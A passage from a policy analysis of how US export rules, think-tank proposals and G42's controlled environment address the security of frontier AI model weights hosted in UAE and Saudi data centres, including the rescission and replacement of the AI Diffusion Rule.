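| A data cap on every interface | SL4 if hardware enforces it, which BIS did not require | OC3 |
| Guards or alarms, no windows, sections of the SCIF manual | SL2 and SL3 | OC3 |
| Staff vetting and an insider-threat programme | SL3 | OC3 |
| Limits on Chinese equipment and custody of shipments | Parts of the SL4 and SL5 supplier measures | OC3, and a few OC4 operations |

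Together, these measures would probably have put a site at SL3, protected against well-organised criminals and most insiders acting alone. This estimate is firmer than the one for FedRAMP High alone, because paragraph 15 filled the baseline's main gap by restricting who and what could reach the weights. Someone who gives more credit to the data caps and the outside assessor might place the site at the bottom of SL4.

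The case against SL4 is that BIS did not require confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data or several independent layers of defence. An OC4 attacker could use one of its zero-days to get around a software cap on outgoing data.

BIS wrote the rule largely to keep advanced models away from China, which can mount OC4 operations routinely and OC5 operations against its highest priorities. The security terms were therefore one or two classes too weak to stop the attacker that worried BIS most. BIS expected capable models to spread in stages, so it may have accepted this gap to let American companies serve foreign customers. It did not explain why it thought these measures were enough.

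### Did any clause address the host state?

Most of the clauses on foreign influence named only Macau and the embargoed countries. Paragraph 18 denied unescorted access to people who had worked for those countries' governments, militaries or intelligence services, but a former Emirati intelligence officer could have qualified for it. The ownership review in paragraph 13 also concerned influence from embargoed countries, so the UAE national security adviser's control of G42 would not in itself have counted against the company.

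Paragraph 14 required procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". In a country with effective police, the government is the party most likely to seize a building full of chips, so this clause applies most directly to the host government. But it covered hardware and did not mention weights. An operator could have complied with a plan to erase its encryption keys, which would also have protected the weights, or with a plan to call the embassy, which would not have protected them.

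Paragraph 2 required a validated end user and its parent companies to have no ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", terms defined elsewhere in the export regulations. BIS wrote those definitions for restrictions on a few countries, including China, and the more plausible reading is that the paragraph covered only end users from those countries. But the definitions describe armed forces, police and intelligence services in general terms. Read literally, the paragraph would have disqualified G42 if it did any work for Emirati security agencies. It would also have disqualified an American cloud company that sold services to the British army, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

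BIS also had diplomatic leverage, because national approvals depended on an arrangement between the two governments. If either side ended it, BIS could revoke the approvals and possibly an American company's right to operate there. That threat would have given the UAE more to lose from a theft, but revocation could not have recovered weights the UAE already had.

No clause covered who employed the guards, who held the building's master keys, or where the operator kept its encryption keys. The terms would have stopped little beyond casual access by a host state acting on its own soil.

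### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS argued that storing weights abroad raises the risk of theft even when the operator is reliable and the country is an ally. It warned that a terrorist group that obtained one advanced model might have that model's abilities permanently. BIS's evidence of diversion was about chips, which Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries. It inferred that weights were at greater risk because they are easier to move.

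BIS accepted that American companies might need to store some copies of their model weights abroad, near foreign customers, to provide good service, and it regarded American leadership in AI as a security interest in itself. The rule did not restrict ordinary online access, so a bank in Riyadh could have used the same model whether the weights were in Saudi Arabia or Virginia.

The Commerce Department under President Trump called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block. Steptoe reports that the administration also objected that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations. TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, citing The Register, reports that companies warned tight limits would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

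The complaint about complexity is plausible, since the rule had two kinds of approval, three sets of quotas and a formula for synthetic data. The warning about Chinese suppliers is a serious argument against chip quotas, because a buyer who can't get enough Nvidia chips may turn to Huawei. It is a weaker argument against the terms for weights, because Gulf customers could still have paid to query the best American models. The diplomatic objection does apply to the weights, because the headquarters test would have let Oracle keep a copy in Abu Dhabi but barred G42 from keeping one next door under identical security. BIS had a reason for the distinction, since US prosecutors can reach Oracle's executives more easily than G42's, but an Emirati official could fairly have taken it as a judgment on the country.

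None of these objections was that FedRAMP High, dedicated machines or staff vetting asked too much of a site holding frontier weights.

### Withdrawn in practice, still on the books

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule had taken effect in January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, noted that BIS planned to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register but gave no date.

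A press release cannot rescind a regulation. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise companies "to comply with the rules as they are published".

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News. The official agenda entry described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a simpler replacement. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

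Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had not done the work needed to repeal the rule, but that the order not to enforce it did count as a rule under the Act. BIS had not sent that order to Congress. The decision does not by itself oblige BIS to resume enforcement.

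In late August 2026, the rule's licence exception, including its clause on weights, was still in the federal government's online code of regulations, as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, labels the rule "defunct", which is accurate in practice but not in law.

A company that copies a closed frontier model to Abu Dhabi must still formally meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, but BIS does not enforce any control written specifically for model weights. General prohibitions, such as those on exports to sanctioned parties, still apply, as do the older licence requirements for advanced chips, which BIS extended in October 2023 to country groups that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The US government can attach conditions to those chip licences, including how the buyer must protect whatever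 runs on the chips.

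## What the critics ask for: the Carnegie and CNAS proposals

After the Commerce Department stopped enforcing its security terms in May 2025, critics of the Gulf deals had to propose their own. Researchers at two Washington think tanks had done so by July. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace drew up conditions for Gulf data centres. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) set out which work could go to the Gulf and which should stay with the United States and its closest allies. All three favoured some kind of deal.

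### The Carnegie conditions

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wrote *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* for readers who would probably never see the contracts. They suggested judging a deal by the number of chips, the companies receiving them, the security measures and the concessions Washington obtained. Under security they listed five conditions, which the host government would back with legal guarantees and the United States would verify. The right-hand column below is an estimate.

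| Condition | Main threat | Effect on weights stored at the site |
|---|---|---|
| No owners, funding or equipment from China, Russia or other US adversaries | Chinese influence over the operator | Closes some routes for tampering |
| NSA guidance, plus the security level for federal contractors with unclassified data | Hackers and dishonest staff | Protects them directly |
| No remote use by Chinese customers to train advanced models or for military or intelligence work | Misuse of rented chips | Very little |
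| US permission before chips change hands | Smuggling | None, since weights can leave over a cable |
| Regular reports on chip location and security, and help for US investigators | Smuggling | Some help after a theft |

Most of the list concerns chips, which were the subject of the deals. Protection of the weights depends largely on the condition about NSA guidance and contractors, which does not specify a standard for the contractors.

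Read literally, the phrase refers to NIST SP 800-171, the contractor rules that RAND lists at SL3. NIST, the federal standards agency, derived them from the middle of its three general baselines. But the phrase may mean FedRAMP High, which the January 2025 export rule paired with the same NSA guidance. The article uses that rule as a benchmark elsewhere.

Like FedRAMP High, NIST SP 800-171 is only one of the measures at its level, so a site that met it and followed the NSA guidance would probably fall between SL2 and SL3. The NSA guidance helps because it advises operators to isolate weight storage, which the NIST contractor rules were not written to address. If the proposal refers to FedRAMP High instead, SL3 is a fair estimate. Either way, the site would probably not stop an ordinary operation by a capable foreign intelligence service (OC4).

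Such services do attack companies bound by contractor rules. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a US Navy contractor's unclassified network. The contractor may not have complied with the rules, so the case doesn't prove that the rules fail, but it shows the kind of attacker they need to protect against.

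The Carnegie paper also sets rough limits on chips. It considers tens of thousands over two to three years a manageable risk if the main aim is to keep frontier development in the United States. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres.

These limits do very little to protect weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a hypothetical two-terabyte model fits on 25 of them. A thief needs only one copy, and a cluster of 20,000 chips, well inside the manageable range, could hold 800.

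### A modest standard for a host they distrust

In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), published in *Foreign Policy* about a week earlier, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that no level of access to American technology or investment would make the UAE and Saudi Arabia fully trustworthy partners. They noted that the Chinese and Emirati air forces had held joint exercises in Xinjiang and that China was Saudi Arabia's top trading partner. They were also struck that Beijing stayed silent when G42 agreed to cut ties with Huawei, since China usually protests when another country drops its technology. They added that both Gulf states had a "disturbing habit of spying on U.S. citizens".

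The Foreign Policy article suggests why the same critics asked for only roughly SL3 a week later. Its proposal relies on limiting what the Gulf gets. American companies could build some data centres there with local partners such as G42, but Washington would bar them from moving their largest and most sophisticated operations. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. US companies and officials would also have enough access to check how the systems were being used. If the most valuable work stays in the United States, a moderate standard may be enough for the rest.

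The difficulty is that a finished frontier model can be among a developer's most valuable assets and still run on a small cluster. Neither article says that such a model must stay out of the Gulf. The Carnegie conditions cover large sites "developing or deploying" advanced models, which implies that some of these models were expected to run there.

A contractor standard is also poorly suited to a threat from the host state. The US government wrote it to protect its own information, held by companies that are mostly on US territory. If someone breaks into an American contractor's server room, the contractor can call the police, who have no interest in stealing the files. A company in Abu Dhabi that follows the same checklist will have good passwords, access logs and locked doors, but the local state can still compel the landlord to cooperate, cancel an engineer's visa or send officers into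 the building.

The Carnegie paper therefore deals with the host mainly through deterrence. In the earlier formula, the host gains from theft only if *B*, the value of the stolen model, exceeds *p × q × L*, the expected punishment. Legal guarantees should raise *q*, the chance that Washington acts on a discovered theft, because a broken written promise is harder to overlook. Inspections and reports should raise *p*, the chance of discovery. The punishment, *L*, comes mostly from the threat to stop licensing new chips. The paper calls this the US government's strongest tool because chips need replacing every three to five years.

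Each of these works better for chips than for weights:

- **Discovery.** David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, said that an auditor could simply visit and count the server racks. The count would be correct on the day after someone copied the weights.
- **Punishment.** Suppose that chips last four years and the host buys them at a steady rate. A cutoff would then cost it about a quarter of its computing power a year, while a stolen model is most useful in its first months. Washington has also loosened this grip, since the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the UAE in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).
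- **Will to punish.** Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, put his confidence that the US government could resolve the deals' security problems against pressure from industry and politicians at "generously, 15 %". He asked what would happen when the king phoned Trump about an official who was trying to stop shipments.

Schneider's number is a guess, but he doubted the inspections because a former senior export-control official told him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had two people in China to visit sites. He thought the department's capacity had barely grown since. Copied weights would be harder to find than missing chips, even with many more inspectors.

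The host could also take the machines openly. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the announcements, raised the possibility that Gulf states would one day "try to seize control of the chips" if AI became important enough to them. If the chips were running when seized, the host would also get whatever was in their memory, including any model weights. No contractor standard would stop that, although a developer that had planned for it might erase the weights in time.

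### Binding the weights to the hardware

In October 2025, Kody McKinley, a US Army special operations veteran who later worked on cyber operations, gave a more technical answer. He supports the Gulf deals because he thinks American data centres can give Washington the kind of influence that military bases once did. But he warns that poor custody of weights or careless handling of keys could let the best models leak.

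In War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), he proposes keeping frontier weights in "hardware-bound enclaves". The weights would be decrypted only inside the part of a chip protected by confidential computing. An independent party would verify the hardware, and the operator would log every access in records open to US auditors. Contracts would include automatic "snapbacks". If a restricted vendor, person or country became involved, the site would lose computing quota and sensitive features until someone verified a fix.

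McKinley doesn't name a RAND level, but his list would probably put a site at SL3 with some SL4 measures. The list includes confidential computing but not SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data or its four independent layers of security.

His proposal would protect the weights from the host better than a contractor standard would, because a local administrator with full privileges could not read them. An attacker with physical access could still use the TEE.fail method to forge an attestation that could also satisfy an independent verifier, and the auditors would then see nothing wrong in the logs.

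The triggers for McKinley's snapbacks are restricted vendors, personnel and jurisdictions, which in practice means mainly China. An Emirati official with a court order would not obviously set one off, and a smaller quota would not recover a copied model. His proposal to switch services automatically to sites in allied countries may be more useful in a crisis. A developer could then erase its Gulf copy without cutting off its customers, so it would have one less commercial reason to hesitate.

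### Egan's line between frontier and subfrontier

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, wanted the United States to sell more AI abroad. She thought that export restrictions alone would push other countries to seek alternatives to American technology, and that electricity shortages could send American companies overseas anyway. To illustrate the electricity problem, she calculated that recent nuclear reactors took an average of 10 years and 5 months to build in the United States and 8 years and 9 months in the UAE.

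She proposed keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while everyone else could have "subfrontier" computing, meaning less than the most advanced models need. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would get secure data centres with enough safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. Her recommendations for the Gulf give no figure for where the frontier begins.

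Egan's rule restricts training by location. A company that fails a security standard can buy better locks, vet its staff and apply again. Under Egan's rule, a company could build the best-protected data centre in the world in Abu Dhabi and still not be allowed to train a frontier model there, because the objection is to the host government.

She gives two main reasons. Training can produce unexpected capabilities, some of them dangerous or militarily useful, and she wants only trusted governments to be close to such a discovery. She also fears that a country with more computing power than the United States would no longer need American partners. To her, the UAE seemed to be hedging. G42 had given up its Chinese investments under its deal with Microsoft, but they reportedly went to another fund controlled by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun.

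Better security at the site would not resolve either concern, because it would not change the UAE's bargaining position and would do very little to stop a government from learning what people on its territory had discovered. A rule based on location is also easier to check, since anyone can find out which country a data centre is in, while verifying that it meets SL4 takes skilled people and a lot of time.

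For Gulf sites, Egan asked for strong cyber and physical security, checks on customers and measures against chip smuggling. She suggested the withdrawn export rule as "a baseline to build upon". A site that met the rule's terms would probably have been at SL3, so her minimum is about SL3.

Egan's line has the same gap as the Carnegie proposal. It governs where companies train models and how much computing power a country gets, but a developer could train a model in Texas and then copy the finished weights to Abu Dhabi. Egan expects sensitive intellectual property to be in Gulf data centres, since she asks for standards to protect it. Keeping training at home protects unfinished models, training methods and early knowledge of what a model can do, but not the finished model once it is abroad.

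### Pine Gap as a precedent

Egan's example of sensitive work on foreign soil is Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the Australian outback that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966 as a joint defence space research facility. The US government maintains and operates it, with staff from both countries. Egan proposes a similar remote site for frontier AI computing, built to US security standards. It would be part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

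Pine Gap shows that the United States will put some of its most secret work in another country for decades under the right arrangement. The site has a treaty, an American operator, and a host government that shares in the work and so has its own reason to keep it secret. Its remoteness also makes strangers easier to notice. Because SL5 calls for Top Secret protection, a site modelled closely on Pine Gap would need much of SL5, at least for its buildings and staff. This is an estimate, since Egan refers only to US security standards.

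Her plan would probably put the stricter site in the more trusted host country. That makes sense if the Australian site trains the newest models while the Gulf site runs older ones. But if the Gulf site also held the newest finished model, the same weights would have around SL5 protection in Australia and SL3 in Abu Dhabi, so a thief would target the Abu Dhabi site.

Unlike an intelligence base, a data centre that serves paying customers also needs open connections to the outside world. Pine Gap is therefore a better model for training, where the operator can cut most connections, than for inference. Egan's comparison is reasonable for her purpose, frontier computing in Australia, but it offers less guidance for a site like Stargate UAE.

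The legal part of the Pine Gap arrangement might be copied in the Gulf. A 2025 Just Security article mentions "data embassies", which would put data in a foreign data centre under US jurisdiction, although it was unclear whether American officials had adopted the idea. Under such an agreement, a search or seizure would breach an international commitment, which should make it more damaging diplomatically. The guards, roads and power lines would still belong to the host. Australia could also cut Pine Gap off from its surroundings, but the United States relies on a long alliance to make that unlikely.

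Close allies can pose the host-state problem too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that even friendly governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. In early 2025 the government of Britain, one of Egan's two preferred partners, reportedly ordered Apple to open up encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew the encryption option for British users. A company in Britain can fight such an order in independent courts, but it would have much less hope of doing so in the UAE, where, as Egan notes, all judicial authority ultimately rests with the hereditary rulers.

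Egan also valued Australia because it is safe from most physical threats, and the war with Iran has since strengthened that argument. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. RAND's security levels do not measure this danger, so a rule about where weights are hosted can cover a risk that requiring SL4 or SL5 would miss.

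### Does the ban hold if sites at home are weak?

A rule about where weights are hosted does not govern how well a data centre in Texas protects them. If American sites lack the security needed to stop Chinese intelligence, as some developers' own security targets suggest, the weights could remain exposed even under a ban on Gulf hosting.

Let *h* be the chance that China steals a model from American sites in a given year, and *g* the chance that it steals the copy in the Gulf. If the two are independent, the Gulf copy raises the total chance of theft from *h* to *h + g(1 − h)*. If *g* is 20%, for illustration, the Gulf copy adds 19 percentage points when American sites are strong and *h* is 5%, and 8 points when they are weak and *h* is 60%. In practice the sites would share software and some staff, so the Gulf copy would probably add less in both cases.

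Against China, a location-based ban is more useful when American sites are more secure, and on its own it could give a false sense of security. Weak security at American sites matters much less against the host state. The UAE would have to attack a site in Texas from abroad, without control over visas, police or the landlord, so keeping the weights out of Abu Dhabi removes its main advantages even if the Texas site is only moderately secure. The ban also reduces the risks of dependence, seizure and bombing, which have little to do with a site's security level.

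Some supporters of the deals argue that weights in the United States are also at risk, so security should improve everywhere. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said that defences against well-resourced states would protect weights in both the UAE and the United States. Their list for the Gulf is more demanding than the Carnegie one. It includes enclaves, monitoring and rate limits on every channel that could carry weights, and protection against side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from things like power use or timing) before the racks go live. It also includes background checks and regular contact with American and Emirati intelligence agencies. An operator that did all of this would probably be close to SL4 against outsiders, but contact with Emirati intelligence would not help if the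 Emirati state itself were trying to steal the weights.

The harm from a ban depends on what a company loses by serving the Gulf from elsewhere. Brookings points out that running a model close to its users improves response times and reduces bandwidth costs, while training can happen almost anywhere. This supports Egan's decision to be strictest about training. For inference, the added delay is often small. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds, and longer on real routes. From Frankfurt the minimum would be about half that. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice the delay, but it might matter for a voice assistant or a program that makes hundreds of short calls in sequence.

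Law may be a bigger obstacle than distance. McKinley says that Saudi and Emirati data rules already favoured hosting inside the country, especially for government and regulated industries. A model's weights and the customer's data must be on the same machine to answer a question, so either the customer or the developer has to send what it holds to a place the other trusts. Gulf governments want to keep their data at home for much the same reason that American critics want to keep the weights in the United States.

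Egan recommends confidential computing to reassure customers of American clouds, because it can hide their data even from the cloud provider. If an Emirati ministry accepted this protection, it could send encrypted questions to a model in Virginia or Frankfurt, and the weights would not have to enter the Gulf. The ministry would then bear the risk of physical tampering that the developer bears when it hosts weights in Abu Dhabi. The ministry might refuse, but Washington could bargain over data rules as well as chips, which neither Egan nor the Carnegie paper proposes.

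### No critic with a numbered level

None of these critics names a RAND level. We found no other critic who demands SL3, SL4 or SL5 by number for a Gulf site, though someone may have done so in testimony or a little-noticed paper. Brookings began a nine-month series on foreign hosting in August 2026, but has so far only asked which workloads could go to which countries and under what conditions.

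Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early warning. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued against building the most important AI clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He feared that someone would steal the weights or that the host would seize the data centres. He wanted security that could withstand state attackers, roughly SL5 if the attacker is China at full effort. He wanted the clusters in America, so he had no need to say what level would make a Gulf site acceptable.

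RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference centres, which run finished models, aims for SL5 and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND set that goal for a purpose-built facility and did not present it as a test for approving the Gulf campuses.

ChinaTalk's May 2025 essay on the deals sets a relative standard. It does not consider the UAE or Saudi Arabia reliable allies, but says it would help a lot if Americans controlled and monitored the sites, physically and digitally, at least as strictly as they do at home. Under that test, a Gulf site could pass at SL2 if the developer's own sites in the United States are at SL2, and would need SL4 only after the developer had reached SL4 at home. The same measures would also protect the weights less well in the Gulf, where the host government is an additional concern.

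## What the deal's defenders accept: G42's controlled environment and the US export permissions

More than a year before the Carnegie and CNAS papers came out, G42 had accepted security terms in return for American technology. Microsoft bought a minority stake in the company for $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Alongside the investment, the UAE signed an intergovernmental assurance agreement, a set of commitments on how G42 would protect what it received. G42 keeps US chips in controlled facilities it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit Core42, traces this environment to the agreement. In July 2026 he told the Aspen Security Forum that Microsoft and the US government had heavily influenced its design, The National reported.

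Early in that partnership, in May 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it might eventually involve sending model weights to the UAE. One option, he said, was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre where Microsoft would keep the chips and weights and restrict physical access. He thought a good way of encrypting weights in use was still at least a year off. G42's later public descriptions of its environment are mostly about chips.

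### What the environment controls

G42 describes a secure computing framework for advanced American chips, developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The company lists physical access controls such as locks and guards, logical controls such as accounts and permissions, staff screening and strict authorisation rules. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* also lists continuous monitoring, logging and separation of the controlled systems from others.

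G42 aligns these controls with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue from which FedRAMP High takes its requirements. This commits G42 to rather little, because a company can follow those principles without meeting either NIST's lowest baseline, which uses 149 of the catalogue's controls, or its highest, which uses 370.

None of the coverage names an outside auditor. Inc. Arabia reports that G42 built the environment and secured approval for it under Commerce Department guidelines, which suggests that American officials reviewed the plan. Such a review is weaker evidence than an inspection of a working site, and much weaker than the yearly outside assessment that BIS's withdrawn 2025 rule would have required.

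G42 has also announced a monitoring system for its American chips. According to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, the company plans to build geolocation checks and cryptographic tracking into its infrastructure so that officials can continuously see where the chips are and how G42 uses them. G42 also promises assurance about the "authorized application" of AI workloads, which is the part of the plan that comes closest to covering models. If the system checked which model each chip was running, it could in principle expose a stolen copy on G42's own machines, but not one on anyone else's.

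The environment was designed to keep chips in place, and it protects weights only as a side effect. Suppose a screened and fully authorised Core42 administrator copies two terabytes of weights from one server to another and then onto a portable drive. The chips haven't moved, so the location check passes, and the log shows an authorised person at work. Monitoring might catch the copying if it is set to flag large transfers, and segregation might prevent it if the administrator's account can't reach the machines that hold the weights. G42's public list of controls doesn't show whether either condition is met. It also doesn't mention a limit on outgoing data, confidential computing or a rule on who holds the encryption keys.

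Al Kaissi, the environment's chief defender, called it the "gold standard" and credited the phrase to the US State Department, though G42 also uses it in its own announcement. At Aspen he described a physical element, meant to prevent chips from being diverted, and a logical element, which covers access to the systems. The logical element could protect weights, provided that the people who control access are not the people the developer is worried about.

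### Why US officials think this is enough

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who proposed counting the server racks, told a conference in June 2025 that each one is about eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so it is easy to check that they are still where they should be, Reuters reported. Sacks was talking about smuggling, and his argument does not apply to model weights, which fit on a portable drive.

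When the Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended it by saying that American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. He didn't connect this to model weights, but it is the defenders' most relevant point about protecting them. If OpenAI and Oracle control the software on the servers, G42 employees have no account they could use to copy a model. The guards, the building and the police remain outside American control, and Lutnick did not address them.

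At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised G42's monitoring plan, a system that tracks semiconductors. He called it "unprecedented" and a standard for broader use, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026).

By July 2026 the government's stated reasons had become mostly diplomatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive technology. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was among the administration's most significant achievements, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (a Wall Street Journal report in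 Hindustan Times). In the same article, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but doubted that this proved it could keep a data centre secure.

Sobolik is right that these are separate questions. A government's loyalty in a war is some evidence that it would not steal from an American company, but no evidence of how well that government can stop a foreign spy.

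### From licences to a list

The Commerce Department gave its first large approvals in November 2025. It allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, provided both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to CEO Insights India's *U.S. Authorises Export of Advanced Semiconductors to Saudi and UAE*. The department's announcement didn't specify the requirements, so outsiders cannot know whether they covered model weights.

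Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would need about 350,000, ten times what the licence allowed. Deliveries were also slow, and only a first batch had reached G42 when Washington changed the rules.

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the category for close allies. It published the change four days later in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Advanced chips still need a licence to enter the country, but BIS drew up a list of exempt buyers.

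| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | – |
| Other companies | No, but BIS has presumed approval since November 2026 | – |

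The deadline therefore applies only to G42 and Core42. OpenAI and Oracle can keep importing chips for Stargate UAE after April 2027 whatever happens to G42. Since they no longer need G42's licence, they may have no legal reason to put their servers inside G42's environment. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company release from November 2025, describes the environment as governing the chips licensed to G42 and lists Stargate UAE among the projects that would benefit. It is unclear whether the environment covers OpenAI's servers today.

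BIS did not mention model weights in the July rule or set a security standard for any site. The closest provision lets the eight American companies import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, without a licence, which helps a developer that wants to guard its own hall.

The exemption for government agencies has probably also lowered the chance that a theft would be discovered, and deterrence depends on that chance. A host that stole a model would need chips to run it. Until July, an Emirati ministry needed US approval to buy them, or had to use G42's and risk appearing in G42's reports. Now the armed forces can buy their own cluster without prior approval. A two-terabyte model fits on 25 older H100 chips, so a small purchase would be enough, and nobody outside the ministry would need to know what the chips were running.

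### What BIS repealed in November

The withdrawn 2025 rule was still formally law in August 2026. BIS ended that with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the interim rule deleted several provisions, including export category 4E091, the only US control written for model weights, and the licence exception that contained the security terms for storing them abroad. It also deleted the validated end user scheme for data centres.

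BIS had never enforced these provisions, so little changed in practice. But a later administration can no longer revive the terms simply by starting to enforce them. The difference between American and Emirati custodians is also gone, and no rule specific to weights now prevents a developer from giving G42 a copy.

The November rule restored one limit that matters to critics of the Gulf deals. A data centre anywhere needs a licence if it gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or around 760 H100s by their usual rating. Suppliers must find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes the limit applies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that these controls bind even the UAE buyers on the exempt list.

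The limit is too high to do much to protect weights. A Chinese company could run thirty copies of the hypothetical two-terabyte model before exceeding it, and could also run stolen weights on chips in China.

The terms that remain come from several places:

| What remains | Whom it binds | Effect on the security of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules on dangerous end uses and end users | Everyone, including exempt buyers | None at the site |
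| The limit on remote computing for Chinese companies, with ownership checks | Data centres using US chips, and their suppliers | Slight |
| A US export control officer in the UAE | BIS itself | Slight, because the officer looks for diverted goods |
| Conditions on the November 2025 licences | Humain, and probably no longer G42 | Unknown |
| The 2024 assurance agreement | The UAE and G42 | Unknown |
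| The Regulated Technology Environment | G42 and Core42, by their own promise | Some |

G42 is probably no longer bound by its licence conditions. Section 750.7(i), a little-noticed clause in the general export regulations, releases exporters and foreign buyers from the conditions on a licence once the same goods can be exported without one. On a literal reading, the July rule therefore freed G42 from conditions on chips it already had, as well as on new ones. BIS may have kept some terms in force by private agreement.

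Saudi Arabia now faces stricter US export terms than the UAE. Humain still holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, according to June Park, a political economist interviewed by the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. On paper, the US government has more power over security at a Humain site than at a G42 site, although it regards the UAE as the closer partner.

### Did Washington lose its grip on the weights?

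A July article in Just Security argued that the US government now had less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf, which might make it harder to protect weights from cyber theft. It also objected that Emirati companies could now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in exchange.

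Al Kaissi answered such commentators without naming them. He said it made "no sense" to think that G42 would relax its security because Washington had recognised it, and that the company would still implement what it had designed with American help.

The two claims are compatible, because Al Kaissi was predicting G42's conduct, while Just Security was describing what Washington could do if that prediction turned out wrong. Before July, BIS could have suspended G42's licence, refused the next one or punished a breach of the conditions. If G42 stopped screening its staff now, it would probably not break any American rule.

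There is good reason to believe Al Kaissi for now. G42 needs BIS to renew its status by April 2027, and BIS has undertaken to weigh an applicant's compliance record, so G42 would be foolish to cut corners. That incentive weakens after the renewal. It also has little to do with protecting weights, because an export-control compliance record mostly covers where the chips went.

Just Security warned in July that lifting the licences removed the limits on China's remote use of data centres in the UAE. The November rule put a limit back, which weakens that objection. Just Security's objection about weights has become stronger, because BIS has since deleted the only control on them.

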